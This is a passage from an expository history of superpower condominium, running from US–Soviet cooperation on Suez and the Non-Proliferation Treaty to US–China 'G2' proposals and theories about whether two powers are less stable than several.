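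Few people openly advocated a condominium in which the two superpowers would jointly manage matters that affected everyone else. The British Labour politician John Strachey did in *On the Prevention of War* (1962), though he wanted them only to maintain the nuclear balance between themselves and stop nuclear weapons from spreading. More often, the word was an accusation. Small states could bargain with one superpower by threatening to turn to the other, and *A 'Condo' on the Gulf*, a 1990 opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor, predicted that a working condominium would redefine diplomacy for them.

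Bull thought that people who suspected a condominium were treating several different ideas as one. In a paper for a conference in The Hague, included in the Institute for Strategic Studies' *The Super-Powers* (1969), he distinguished joint government, which the victors had tried in Germany, from a looser joint management based on a shared idea of world order. The two powers might enforce one policy everywhere, or each might run its own part of the globe. They might deal only with nuclear weapons or with all of world politics, and they might or might not write down their rights and duties.

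Bull found no joint hegemony in any of these senses. The superpowers sometimes behaved as if they had an understanding, but they followed no agreed plan, because each still feared the other more than it feared anyone else. Both wanted to contain China, for example, yet each also valued China as a check on its rival.

The Australian scholar Coral Bell used a weaker term, "shadow condominium". The Fletcher Forum's *A Condominium Without Commitments* explains it as informal coordination, in which powers tacitly accept each other's spheres of influence to preserve the balance between them. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 comes close to this. The National Interest's *Two Cheers for Yalta* cites it as a case of shared interest in avoiding war. The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, and the United States promised not to invade and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey.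 Neither government consulted Fidel Castro, who retaliated by refusing to let inspectors into Cuba.

### Suez, 1956

Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt in the autumn of 1956, after it nationalised the Suez Canal. The Soviet Union voted for an American ceasefire resolution in the UN General Assembly. On 5 November the Soviet prime minister, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to President Dwight Eisenhower proposing that their two countries use their naval and air forces together, with the UN's backing, to stop the war. He argued that they bore "particular responsibility" for doing so as the great powers with hydrogen bombs (*Marshal Bulganin's Messages to President Eisenhower, Sir Anthony Eden, M. Mollet*, Keesing's Record of World Events, 1956).

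Soviet troops had attacked Budapest the day before, and Moscow gave Bulganin's letter to the press before it reached Washington. The White House called the idea "unthinkable" and an attempt to distract attention from Hungary. Eisenhower (1956) wrote in his formal reply, *Message From President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Bulganin*, that no forces, Soviet or other, should enter the area except under a UN mandate.

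The superpowers then each put pressure on Britain and France. Bulganin asked the British prime minister how Britain would have fared against a stronger state with "rocket techniques". The Americans withheld financial support while the pound was falling, which probably mattered more. Britain and France stopped fighting on 6 November and later withdrew.

Suez was not even a tacit condominium, since one of Washington's aims was to keep Soviet forces out of the Middle East. But Britain and France, both permanent members of the Security Council, learned that they could not fight a war that both superpowers opposed. French leaders concluded that they couldn't rely on American protection and sped up work on a nuclear weapon, which France tested in 1960.

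### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

China tested a bomb in 1964, bringing the number of nuclear powers to five. The next year, the superpowers each proposed a treaty against the further spread of nuclear weapons, but they disagreed about West Germany. Washington had suggested a NATO fleet, the Multilateral Force, in which West Germans and other allies would help crew ships carrying nuclear missiles. Moscow would not sign a treaty that allowed such a fleet.

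Soviet and American negotiators found a compromise in late 1966. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would forbid the nuclear powers to transfer weapons, or control over them, to anyone, which ruled out the proposed NATO nuclear fleet. It would not address American weapons in West Germany that stayed under American control, or nuclear planning within NATO, and the Soviet Union stopped contesting both.

On 24 August 1967 the American and Soviet delegates in Geneva submitted separate but identical drafts of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament committee of eighteen states. They left the article on inspections blank. Moscow wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect West German plants, while Western European governments wanted to keep relying on Euratom, their own organisation. In January 1968 the two powers completed the article with wording that allowed the IAEA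 and Euratom to work together.

Other states could still change parts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The 1967 drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, and the superpowers added a binding article after Mexico and others objected. Mexico also obtained stronger wording on sharing civilian nuclear technology. Italy proposed a time limit, and the final treaty had an initial term of 25 years, after which the members would decide whether to extend it. The General Assembly endorsed the text in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and it took effect in March 1970.

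| Party | What it conceded | What it gained |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Plans to share control of nuclear weapons with allies | Fewer governments, including its own allies, that could start a nuclear war |
| Soviet Union | Its objections to American-controlled weapons in West Germany | A barrier to a West German bomb |
| States without nuclear weapons | The right to make or acquire them, and freedom from inspection of civilian nuclear material | Help with peaceful technology, a promise of disarmament talks, review conferences, and the same restrictions on their neighbours |

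The treaty recognised as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1967. According to its preamble, printed in the International Peace Institute's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010), the spread of nuclear weapons "would seriously enhance the danger of nuclear war". This gave every state a reason to want the treaty, but its obligations were unequal. Non-nuclear members had to accept inspections, while the nuclear powers promised only to negotiate on disarmament "in good faith", with no deadline. The superpowers had about 39,000 warheads between them in 1968 and more than 60,000 by the mid-1980s.

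Amending the treaty requires the consent of every nuclear-weapon state that belongs to it, much like amending the UN Charter. The other members' main leverage was the treaty's time limit. They gave it up in 1995, when they extended the treaty indefinitely in return for commitments that included completing a ban on nuclear tests.

### Protests from outside and from allies

China condemned the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a fraud by the two superpowers. This was part of its wider charge that the American "imperialists" were colluding with the Soviet "revisionists", Beijing's term for communists who had abandoned the cause. France also saw the treaty as a superpower monopoly and refused to sign, but said it would behave as if it had. Both countries kept their nuclear weapons and joined the treaty in 1992.

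West Germany had more to lose. In 1954 it had promised its allies not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, but the treaty would extend that promise to its main enemy, the Soviet Union. In February 1967 Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger complained of "atomic complicity" between the superpowers. Konrad Adenauer, chancellor until 1963, compared the treaty to the Morgenthau Plan, a wartime American proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry. German companies also feared that inspectors would steal their secrets. West Germany signed the treaty in November 1969, under Willy Brandt, and ratified it in 1975.

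India wanted protection from China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962. In 1967 an Indian envoy visited Moscow and Washington to ask both governments to support a guarantee against nuclear attack, but did not get one that satisfied India. India then refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let China keep its weapons and put no limits on the superpowers' own. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Pakistan did not join the treaty because India had not, and Israel never joined either.

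China objected to the superpowers acting together, but India would have welcomed a joint guarantee from them if the guarantee had been strong enough.

### Coe and Vaynman's argument about collusion

Scholars disagree about whether the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty is a bargain or a cartel. In the usual account, which appears in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Forum, No. 8* (2015), states gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that the bargain could not have worked without coercion by both superpowers, but that the superpowers could coerce only a few states, so most had to comply willingly.

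Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bomb is worth 10 to a country and its superpower patron can threaten to withdraw help worth 12. The threat works unless the rival superpower offers to replace some of that help. If the rival offers help worth 5, the country loses only 7 in help by building the bomb, so it goes ahead, and the patron loses an ally without stopping the bomb. If the superpowers agree not to exploit each other's quarrels in this way, the threat works again. If the country's neighbours also give up nuclear weapons, a bomb may be worth only 4 to it, and no threat may be needed.

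Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers became interested in colluding because of their experience with allies that had acquired the bomb. They document how the superpowers cooperated to negotiate and enforce the treaty, and support their theory with data on how the two reacted to states that refused to join or broke the rules. They conclude that the treaty system substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had doubted.

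Events in South Africa fit the argument well. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa, which had not joined the treaty, was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. American satellites confirmed this, and South Africa abandoned the test after pressure from both superpowers and Western European governments. But it then built six bombs in secret and dismantled them only around 1990.

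The historian Leopoldo Nuti, who reviewed the article in Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, thinks it overemphasises the superpowers' trouble with France and China. He gives more weight to Soviet fear of West Germany. He also argues that once each superpower could destroy the other, both had to accept the situation in Europe and stabilise it. The negotiations are evidence for his point about Germany, since the main deadlock was over German access to American weapons.

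Nuti adds that both governments put their wider strategy ahead of non-proliferation when the two conflicted. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, for example, the United States needed Pakistan's help to supply the Afghan resistance. Hal Brands, another reviewer in the forum, quotes the American defence secretary, Harold Brown, as saying of Washington's objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme, "we will now set that aside for the time being". Pakistan was able to build most of what it needed for a bomb during the 1980s.

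The two powers therefore seem to have colluded, but only selectively. The overall effect is hard to measure because most members had no weapons programme to abandon.

### The 1973 agreement on preventing nuclear war

In 1972 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed that the superpowers promise never to use nuclear weapons against each other. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, thought this would undermine NATO, which relied on the threat of American nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet invasion, and would seem to leave Moscow free to act against China. He asked a British diplomat, Thomas Brimelow, to help redraft the text, and did not tell most other allies about it until late in the negotiations.

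Nixon and Brezhnev signed a milder agreement in Washington on 22 June 1973. Article IV (United Nations, 1974) required the United States and the Soviet Union to "immediately enter into urgent consultations" if relations between them, or between either of them and another country, seemed to risk nuclear war. It also covered disputes between other countries that might draw them in.

The 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War came closer to a general condominium than anything in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it could apply to a crisis anywhere and no other state had a part in it. But the text did not require the superpowers to agree or to impose a solution. In its commentary, the State Department stressed that they could inform other governments about their consultations and that existing alliance obligations still applied. Kissinger later called the agreement only "marginally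 useful", according to Wikipedia's *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War*.

### The October war and the end of détente

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, less than four months after the signing. Soviet leaders had learned of the plan a few days earlier and did not tell Washington, though they evacuated Soviet families from both countries. Both superpowers soon began flying weapons to their clients.

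The superpowers then worked together for a few days. Kissinger, by now secretary of state, flew to Moscow and agreed the text of a ceasefire resolution with Brezhnev, and the Security Council adopted it within hours on 22 October. The fighting continued, and Israeli troops surrounded an Egyptian army. On 24 October Brezhnev repeated Bulganin's offer, proposing that the superpowers send troops to Egypt together, but added that he might act alone if Nixon refused. The United States put its forces on a worldwide alert and rejected the proposal, and the Council sent a UN force without troops from any permanent member.

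The allies resented both the cooperation and the confrontation. Washington had raised the alert without consulting them, even though it affected American bases on their soil. The French foreign minister, Michel Jobert, complained that the superpowers had treated Europe as a "non-person". Over the following months Kissinger negotiated the Israeli withdrawals himself and largely excluded the Soviet Union, while Egypt moved towards the American side.

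In Angola, which became independent from Portugal in November 1975, the superpowers backed rival movements. South Africa invaded on the side of the American-backed groups. Cuba sent thousands of troops to support the Marxist government, and the Soviet Union armed and helped transport them. The decision to intervene appears to have been Cuba's own, but officials in Washington saw the intervention as Soviet expansion. President Gerald Ford stopped using the word "détente" in 1976. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union and asked the Senate to delay considering a treaty limiting nuclear arms.

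RAND (1982) described the two governments as playing different games, with conflicting objectives and different assumptions about their relations. Virginia Quarterly Review put more blame on perceptions, arguing that American officials sometimes exaggerated the danger of events involving Moscow and that Afghanistan had never been an important American concern. RAND's explanation fits the 1970s as a whole better. In 1972 the superpowers had promised not to seek "unilateral advantage" at each other's expense. The Americans took this to mean restraint in poorer countries, but the Soviets had said openly that they would keep supporting revolutionary movements there.

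### Why the treaty lasted

American and Soviet officials continued to cooperate against nuclear proliferation after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. They had helped found a group of nuclear suppliers in 1975, in response to India's nuclear test, and from late 1982 they met regularly to discuss countries that might be seeking a bomb.

The United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate against nuclear proliferation because stopping a new nuclear power usually helped both of them. The Soviet Union gained from a non-nuclear West Germany without the United States losing anything it badly wanted. In Egypt and Angola, one superpower could improve its position only at the other's expense, and a promise to consult did not change that.

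Breaches of the treaty were also easier to identify, because it banned specific acts and inspectors had material to count, though they could miss secret work. But nobody had defined a "unilateral advantage", so each side could accuse the other of seeking one while insisting that it had kept its own promises.

Strachey's narrow condominium therefore came closer to reality than a general one. Bull had objected that the superpowers could not control the spread of nuclear weapons without managing many other matters too. He was partly right, since American protection made it easier for West Germany and Japan to forgo nuclear weapons. But each superpower managed most of these matters within its own alliance, so the two rarely had to make decisions together. Many other members also wanted the treaty for their own safety, so some of its support did not depend on good relations between Washington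 and Moscow.

The superpowers' own arsenals remain the main grievance. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank, warned in January 2026 that a nuclear arms race among the United States, Russia and China would give countries that had renounced the bomb a reason to reconsider.

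## The "G2" and proposals for joint US–Chinese leadership

Talk of a superpower condominium faded when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 and left the United States without an equal. It returned in the 2000s, when China's economy was growing by about 10 percent a year and American writers began to propose a "G2". The name is modeled on the G7 and G20 forums of large economies, and people have used it for three different ideas.

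| Meaning of "G2" | What the two powers would do | What it would mean for other states | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular consultation | Compare positions, mainly on the economy, before wider meetings | They keep their votes but may face a position the two have already agreed | The Strategic and Economic Dialogue, 2009–2016 |
| Joint leadership | Agree on rules or settlements and bring others along | They can refuse, but they rarely write the terms | The joint climate announcement of 2014 |
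| Division into spheres | Leave each other's regions alone | They can no longer turn to one power for help against the other | None that both have accepted |

### Bergsten and Brzezinski

C. Fred Bergsten, an economist and former US Treasury official, first proposed a G2 in his 2005 book *The United States and the World Economy* and made the idea widely known in a 2008 article, "A Partnership of Equals". He complained that China had the world's largest trade surplus, yet said it should have no obligation to open its markets further in the Doha Round of world trade talks. China was also signing trade deals with its neighbours that he considered weak, according to extracts in China Economics Blog's *BERGSTEN on China's trade challenge* (2008). He feared that these deals would grow into an Asian bloc and split the world economy in three. He proposed offering China "joint leadership of the global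 economic system" (quoted by Rising Powers Initiative) so that it would have more reason to uphold the rules.

A year later, in *Two's Company*, Bergsten (2009) described a more modest G2, "a caucus of the two" that would help existing institutions work better, and denied that it was a condominium. The United States led the high-income countries and China the emerging ones, and each group produced half of the world's output. The two countries were also the largest traders and polluters, and the United States was the largest debtor and China the largest creditor. Bergsten argued that no trade round, climate agreement or correction of financial imbalances could therefore succeed unless both supported it.

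Bergsten later told the US Senate that he wanted only two members because, in his view, the European Union was a third economic superpower but seldom took a common position, and the G20 was too large to steer anything (Bergsten 2012, in *Assessing the Strategic and Economic Dialogue*). He thought the two governments should never announce the G2 or even acknowledge it. The World Bank's president and chief economist similarly said in 2009, "Without a strong G2, the G20 will disappoint" (quoted in Garret 2010).

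These premises support the conclusion that both countries can block progress, but not that the two will agree or that others will follow if they do.

Zbigniew Brzezinski proposed a wider partnership. As President Carter's national security adviser, he had helped negotiate diplomatic relations with China in 1978, and he spoke in Beijing at their thirtieth anniversary. *Moving toward a reconciliation of civilizations* (Brzezinski, 2009) called for "an informal G2" whose leaders would meet regularly to discuss world affairs in general. He wanted the two countries to work together on Iran, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, climate change and nuclear disarmament. He suggested they might also mediate informally between India and Pakistan and explore a standby UN force for failed states. He said the partnership would not be directed against anyone or weaken American ties with Europe and Japan.

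Brzezinski's main premise was that the United States and China depended on each other so heavily that both would suffer if either ignored that dependence. But he attributed the success of 1978 to the threat both governments saw in the Soviet Union, and in 2009 they had no common enemy. The financial crisis gave them a common danger for only a few years, and Jervis's account of concerts gives little reason to expect trade alone to hold rivals together.

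### Economy and Segal's objection and Wen's refusal

Elizabeth Economy and Adam Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, answered both men in "The G-2 Mirage" (2009). They argued that the two governments cooperated poorly because their interests, values and capabilities did not match. A grander relationship, they said, would not change that and would raise hopes the governments could not fulfil. They wanted Washington to coordinate its China policy with Japan, the European Union and other allies first.

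Bergsten replied that China would see this as an attempt to surround it and that the allies would refuse to take part. He also noticed that Economy and Segal wanted a single high-level negotiation with Beijing, ideally led from the White House, which was close to the annual summits he had recommended. The two sides therefore disagreed more about whom Washington should talk to first and how much it should expect than about whether to talk.

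Chinese Premier Wen Jiabao rejected the idea of joint leadership with the United States. At a summit with the European Union in Prague in May 2009, he called the view that two countries would manage the world "baseless and wrong" (China Daily's *Wen rejects allegation of China, US monopolizing world affairs in future* (2009)). According to China Daily's report of their meeting in Beijing that November, he told President Barack Obama the same and gave three reasons: China was still a developing country, it would not align itself with any country or bloc, and all nations should decide global issues. But he added that cooperation between the two countries could play "a unique role".

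Wen's first reason had practical value, since developing countries had lighter obligations in trade and climate agreements. Chinese scholars also suspected a trap. *No Rush into Marriage*, Godement's June 2009 survey of Chinese debates, includes a warning from three Tsinghua University researchers, who thought Washington was holding out the prospect of joint management to win concessions on the dollar, intellectual property and human rights. The summary of Bergsten's 2008 article supports their suspicion, because it recommends sharing leadership "to encourage better behavior". The Tsinghua researchers preferred a new joint communiqué setting clearer rules for US–Chinese relations.

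### The dialogue and the summit of 2009

In July 2009 the Obama administration held the first Strategic and Economic Dialogue, an annual meeting of senior ministers from both countries, though it did not adopt the term "G2". At a hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2009) that September, the chairman said the dialogue "sounded more like a G–2" and asked whether allies resented it. A State Department official replied that China was "not the only partner". Brookings' *How a G-2 Would Hurt* reported worries from Japan to India that America would adopt a "China first" approach.

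Bergsten thought the dialogue had helped to persuade China to let its currency rise, which made Chinese exports more expensive. By 2012 the currency had gained more than 40 per cent against the dollar since 2005, and China's surplus on trade and other current payments had fallen from over 10 per cent of its output in 2007 to under 3 per cent. He accepted that China also had to see the change as good for itself. He found only "fleeting references" in the official summary to the euro crisis and lending by the International Monetary Fund, which he said a true G2 would have dealt with. The dialogue was more useful for handling complaints between the two countries than for steering the world economy.

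Obama and President Hu Jintao came closer to joint leadership in their statement of 17 November 2009, reproduced in the USC U.S.-China Institute's *U.S.-China Joint Statement* (2009). They supported better relations between India and Pakistan and said that their countries would "work together to promote peace, stability and development" in South Asia. India took this to mean that China, which had fought India in 1962 and was a close partner of Pakistan, would have an American-approved role in India's most sensitive dispute.

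India answered the next day that "a third country role cannot be envisaged nor is it necessary". The foreign minister told the Indian parliament in a written answer, Lok Sabha's *Sino-US Joint Statement* (2009), that Washington had since assured India that it agreed. His answer quoted the passage on Pakistan but left out the sentence about the two powers working together. Carnegie Endowment's *US-China Cooperation in South Asia* (2011) notes that the next joint statement, of January 2011, did not explicitly mention collaboration in the region.

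India had more influence than most third parties because the United States wanted it as a partner, partly to counterbalance China. Washington had little to gain from a joint role in South Asia that would lose it India's trust.

The 2009 statement also described respect for each other's "core interests" as extremely important. China uses this phrase for Taiwan and Tibet, among other subjects, and the Americans kept it out of the 2011 statement.

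### Copenhagen, December 2009

Obama and Hu had also promised to work for a successful UN climate conference in Copenhagen. It opened three weeks later, and the United States and China, the two largest emitters, soon quarrelled over whether outsiders could verify China's emissions cuts. A Chinese vice foreign minister appeared to accept some scrutiny only after Hillary Clinton, the US secretary of state, had backed a goal of $100 billion a year for developing countries, according to C2ES's *15th Session of the Conference of the Parties*.

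On 18 December, the last day of the Copenhagen conference, Obama tried to arrange another meeting with Wen. In a briefing published by The American Presidency Project, White House officials said the Chinese promised to call back. Beijing Review (2010) explains that Wen had decided to see the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa first, whose countries formed the BASIC negotiating group with China. Obama and Clinton walked into the group's meeting uninvited, and the five leaders settled the terms there. The Hindu's *Hard Choices at Copenhagen* credits that meeting with saving the conference from collapse.

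The resulting Copenhagen Accord set a goal of keeping warming below two degrees but relied on voluntary pledges. European leaders, who had wanted more, were not in the room. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009) records that delegates had argued for two weeks about small groups drafting texts for everyone. Several governments objected to the accord partly for this reason, and the conference only "took note" of it.

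The Copenhagen climate summit supports Bergsten's claim that nothing could pass without the two powers. It gives less support to his remedy, because China preferred to bargain alongside other developing countries, which shared its dislike of outside scrutiny. China would have lost those allies if it had made a private deal with Obama. Christoff (2010) adds in *Cold Climate in Copenhagen* that domestic politics constrained both governments. The US Senate, for example, had not passed a climate law.

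The best example of Bergsten's caucus came in November 2014, when Obama and Hu's successor, Xi Jinping, jointly announced their climate targets. The United States would cut emissions to 26–28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025, and China's emissions would peak around 2030. The announcement made it harder for other countries to wait for the two largest emitters to act, and it helped to produce the Paris Agreement of 2015. The 2014 deal was easier to make because each government chose its own target and neither could enforce the other's. In June 2017 Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement.

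### Xi's formula of 2013

Xi met Obama in California in June 2013 and proposed a "new type of great power relations", in which the two countries would avoid conflict, respect each other's core interests and cooperate for mutual benefit. The National Interest's *U.S., China and Thucydides* links the proposal to Chinese leaders' study of history and to the fear that a rising power and an established one are bound to fight.

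The Malaysian scholar Ngeow Chow Bing distinguishes this formula from the G2 in a collection of essays by Hass, Kim and Solís, *Indo-Pacific perspectives on the prospect of a US-China G2*. China asked for respect for its sovereignty and non-negotiable interests, whereas the Americans had offered it a share in running existing institutions.

American officials used Xi's phrase at first. On 20 November 2013 Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice, said the United States wanted to put the new model into practice. Three days later China declared an air defence zone over the East China Sea that covered islands administered by Japan, and required aircraft in the zone to identify themselves. The United States flew bombers through it without notice. By the end of 2014 American officials had largely stopped using the phrase. They had reason to fear that using it would seem to endorse China's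 claims to Taiwan and to disputed seas, and Japan and other allies disliked a formula that treated only two countries in Asia as great powers.

### Busan and the summits of 2026

Trump revived the "G2" label on 30 October 2025, when he wrote that "the G2 will be convening shortly" before meeting Xi in Busan, South Korea. The two countries had spent much of the year in a trade war. Trump agreed to pause further economic pressure and technology restrictions, and Xi agreed to restore exports of rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets and many weapons.

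Trump then visited Beijing in May 2026, two months late because of the war with Iran. In *Why Beijing isn’t taking the bait with Trump*, Hass (2026) reports that China signalled it would buy 200 Boeing aircraft, when the Americans had hoped for 500. Trump accepted Xi's description of the relationship as one of "constructive strategic stability". Hass considers this a breakthrough for Xi, who had failed since 2012 to get an American president to adopt one of his formulas. The two met again in September, and in Shenzhen in November, and discussed artificial intelligence among other subjects.

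Beijing publicly rejected the term "G2". Hass gives four reasons for its general caution:

- Chinese leaders think time is on their side and don't want to pay more than they must for calm.
- They doubt that Trump's friendliness will outlast his presidency.
- They see competitive American policies, such as the aim of unchallenged technological dominance, continuing underneath it.
- Xi is busy with a slow economy, a purge of the armed forces and the party congress of 2027.

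These reasons explain well why Xi has offered Trump little, but Wen's reasons from 2009 probably still explain more of the refusal to use the term "G2", since accepting the label would not require Xi to order any aircraft. Wen's modesty about China's standing is less convincing now that Chinese commentators describe the two countries as equals. But China still presents itself as a defender of developing countries and of decision-making by all states, and a public G2 would make that harder to believe.

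### Shared rule or separate spheres

Ngeow argues that Trump means something quite different by "G2" than Bergsten and Brzezinski did. In his reading, Trump's G2 is a hierarchy with two countries at the top, in which deals matter more than institutions. A bargain that tacitly accepted spheres of influence could then resemble Xi's 2013 formula.

Some American behaviour fits this argument. Trump has moved aircraft carriers and missile defences from East Asia to the Middle East, questioned whether Americans should travel 9,500 miles to fight over Taiwan, and said he would consult Xi about selling arms to the island. He has also pressured Panama to limit Chinese influence in the western hemisphere.

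Other American policies suggest that Washington hasn't accepted a Chinese sphere of influence in East Asia. In December 2025 it announced an $11 billion arms package for Taiwan, its largest ever. Under its 2026 defence strategy, it still plans to deny China control of the island chain that runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. China hasn't accepted an American sphere in Latin America either. John Lee, an Australian contributor to the same collection, thinks Trump uses "G2" simply to mean that the United States and China are the two strongest countries. That is the safest reading so far, because each power still contests the other's position in its own neighbourhood.

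The United States and China have not exercised much joint leadership either. When Thailand and Cambodia fought over their border in 2025, both powers offered to mediate. Trump used tariff negotiations to press the two countries into a ceasefire, which they agreed to on 28 July at talks hosted by Malaysia. Officially, the United States "co-organised" the talks with China's "active participation". The Indonesian essayist Klaus Heinrich Raditio sees this as competition for credit. The ceasefire did not last.

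### How other states have responded

Trump's tariffs and China's growing strength were already leading many governments to reduce their dependence on both powers before he used the term "G2". This makes it hard to tell which of their decisions are responses to the "G2" itself.

Japan has tried to keep the United States engaged while preparing to rely on it less. It stood by its promise to invest and finance $550 billion in the United States even after the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that had prompted it. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, arranged to see Trump in March 2026, before his planned trip to Beijing. Japan is also revising its main security documents, and its agreement with the Philippines allowing their troops to visit each other's countries took effect in September 2025, a month before Trump and Xi met in Busan.

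According to Lee, Australia's government likes the calmer tone between Washington and Beijing but worries that Trump and a few advisers negotiate without telling allies much. It has been building ties with its neighbours. In August 2025 it chose a Japanese design for its new frigates, and in November it concluded a treaty with Indonesia under which the two countries would consult each other about security threats.

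South-East Asian states have moved in several directions at once:

- The Philippines, which had publicised Chinese behaviour in disputed waters, resumed formal talks with China on 29 January 2026 after a break of more than a year.
- Indonesia decided in October 2025 to buy 42 Chinese fighter jets, then signed a trade agreement with the United States in February.
- Singapore launched a trade and investment partnership with 15 other small and medium-sized economies in the autumn of 2025. Its foreign minister called the calm between the powers "a tactical pause".

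India signed a ten-year defence framework with the United States on 31 October 2025, the day after the Trump–Xi meeting in Busan, although the two countries had prepared it earlier. In January 2026 India concluded talks on a trade agreement with the European Union that had begun in 2007.

China's controls on rare earths had hurt European factories, but Europe had no part in negotiating the Busan truce that eased them. In December 2025 the European Commission adopted a plan to spend €3 billion on alternative supplies of critical raw materials.

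Taiwan has the most to lose from a bargain between the United States and China. Its government aims to raise defence spending above 3 per cent of GDP in 2026 and to 5 per cent by 2030, but in early 2026 opposition parties were resisting a $40 billion special budget.

### Whether a G2 ever existed

Regular consultation is the only form of G2 that clearly existed for years and then ended. The Strategic and Economic Dialogue met every year from 2009 to 2016. The first Trump administration replaced it with several new dialogues, and the economic one met only once, in July 2017. The two governments stopped using the arrangement as they moved towards a trade war, though neither renounced it.

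The United States and China exercised joint leadership only on climate, for about two years. It ended because American voters chose a president who opposed the policy, which illustrates Jervis's point that leaders cannot bind their successors. In South Asia, joint leadership never got beyond the wording of the 2009 statement, because India objected the next day and Washington backed away. The two powers have never accepted a division into spheres of influence.

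The truce since Busan has lasted thirteen months, but it mainly limits what the two countries do to each other. Writing in September 2026, Hass saw no effort to develop a shared agenda for problems that affect everyone. Bergsten still expects one eventually. *Leading the Way* (Arora 2022), a review of his latest book, reports his view that the United States will inevitably have to share economic leadership with China. He may be right about the economics, but since 2009 American presidents have usually wanted China's help with particular problems, while Chinese leaders have usually wanted to handle their own problems without interference.

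## Are two powers less stable than several?

Bergsten limited his G2 to two members because he thought a larger group could not steer anything. Others think pairs are especially fragile. A 2014 essay in The American Interest called bipolarity, a system with two leading powers, "the least stable of systems". Part of the disagreement is about the word "stable", which can mean that the powers avoid war with each other or that their cooperation lasts. For four decades from 1948, the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war with each other, but their cooperation repeatedly broke down.

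### War between two powers

Waltz (1988) argues in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* that two great powers are less likely to fight a major war than several. When there are several, governments cannot be sure who threatens whom or who will deal with a threat. They also depend on allies they cannot control. In 1914 Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary, because the collapse of its ally would have left it alone in the middle of Europe.

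In a world of two great powers, each knows that the other is the main danger and responds quickly to its actions. Each can also risk offending its allies, as the United States did over Suez. Waltz admits that two rivals tend to overreact to each other, but he considers overreaction a smaller evil than miscalculation, since at worst it leads to spending on unnecessary arms and "possibly the fighting of limited wars".

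Those wars were limited mainly for the superpowers. The Korean War probably killed more than two million people, most of them Korean. Waltz's evidence is also thin, because the Cold War is the only modern period with just two great powers, and both had nuclear weapons for most of it.

Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, reached the opposite conclusion about war. They argued in part that it is harder for a quarrel to grow into a war when each power must divide its attention among more rivals. If there are two powers, each can concentrate entirely on the other, but if there are five, each has on average only a quarter of its attention for any one rival. Waltz thinks divided attention leads governments to overlook a danger until it is too late. Both effects are plausible, and theory alone cannot determine which is larger.

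Neither argument has much bearing on joint rule. Waltz describes two states "united in their mutual antagonism", which avoid war because they watch each other closely. Jervis allows that Waltz may be right about war but suspects two powers would find it harder to keep up a high level of cooperation.

### Who helps a cheated partner?

Jervis's main reason is that two powers have no "safety net" of other powers that might help if one cheats the other. After 1945 no third state could do much to help a superpower if the other cheated it, so both had more to fear from cooperating.

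The threshold for lasting cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, (T − R)/(T − P), shows how much outside help might matter. With the earlier payoffs of 5 for cheating (T), 3 for mutual cooperation (R) and 1 for mutual defection (P), each power must give the next round a weight of at least 0.5 for cooperation to last.

Suppose that other powers punish a cheat and reduce T to 4. The threshold falls to (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) ≈ 0.33, so cooperation can survive among less patient governments. These numbers are only an illustration, and the result depends on what the cheat expects the others to do:

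| What a cheat expects from other powers | T | Lowest weight on the future |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as in a pair | 5 | 0.50 |
| Certain punishment | 4 | 0.33 |
| An even chance of punishment | 4.5 on average | 0.43 |
| Support for the cheat | 6 | 0.60 |

A third power can make cooperation harder if it might side with a power that cheats. Two powers on their own do not face this risk of shifting coalitions.

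Larger groups also have trouble punishing cheats. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, points out that in a pair, a power that retaliates hurts only the cheat. If one of twenty partners retaliates by breaking the shared rules, all the others suffer too and may start breaking the rules themselves. Each member would also prefer to leave the punishing to others, a form of free-riding. Russia benefited from this in 1870, when it renounced the Black Sea clauses and Britain was unwilling to enforce them without France. Common rules and joint enforcement can direct the punishment at the offender, but the members have to cooperate to create them.

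The economist Mancur Olson conjectured that only a small number of countries could sustain full cooperation without an outside enforcer. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, proved this for one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with many players. He also found that the limit depends on the problem and can range from fewer than three countries to 200 or more.

The pair's advantage therefore depends on whether two powers are enough for the task. Oye notes that deals among fewer states usually bring smaller gains and leave outsiders worse off, who may then try to undermine them. Two countries can lower tariffs for each other whatever the rest do, but a single outside supplier can defeat their embargo on a critical technology.

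### Settling disputes without a mediator

In a pair, both members are parties to every dispute. This is a serious weakness because, according to Jervis, states tend to underestimate how much others are cooperating and how often their own behaviour looks like cheating. Two governments that both mean to keep an agreement can therefore each conclude that the other has broken it. Austria and Prussia accused each other of breaking their agreement in Holstein in 1866, and they had no umpire to decide between them.

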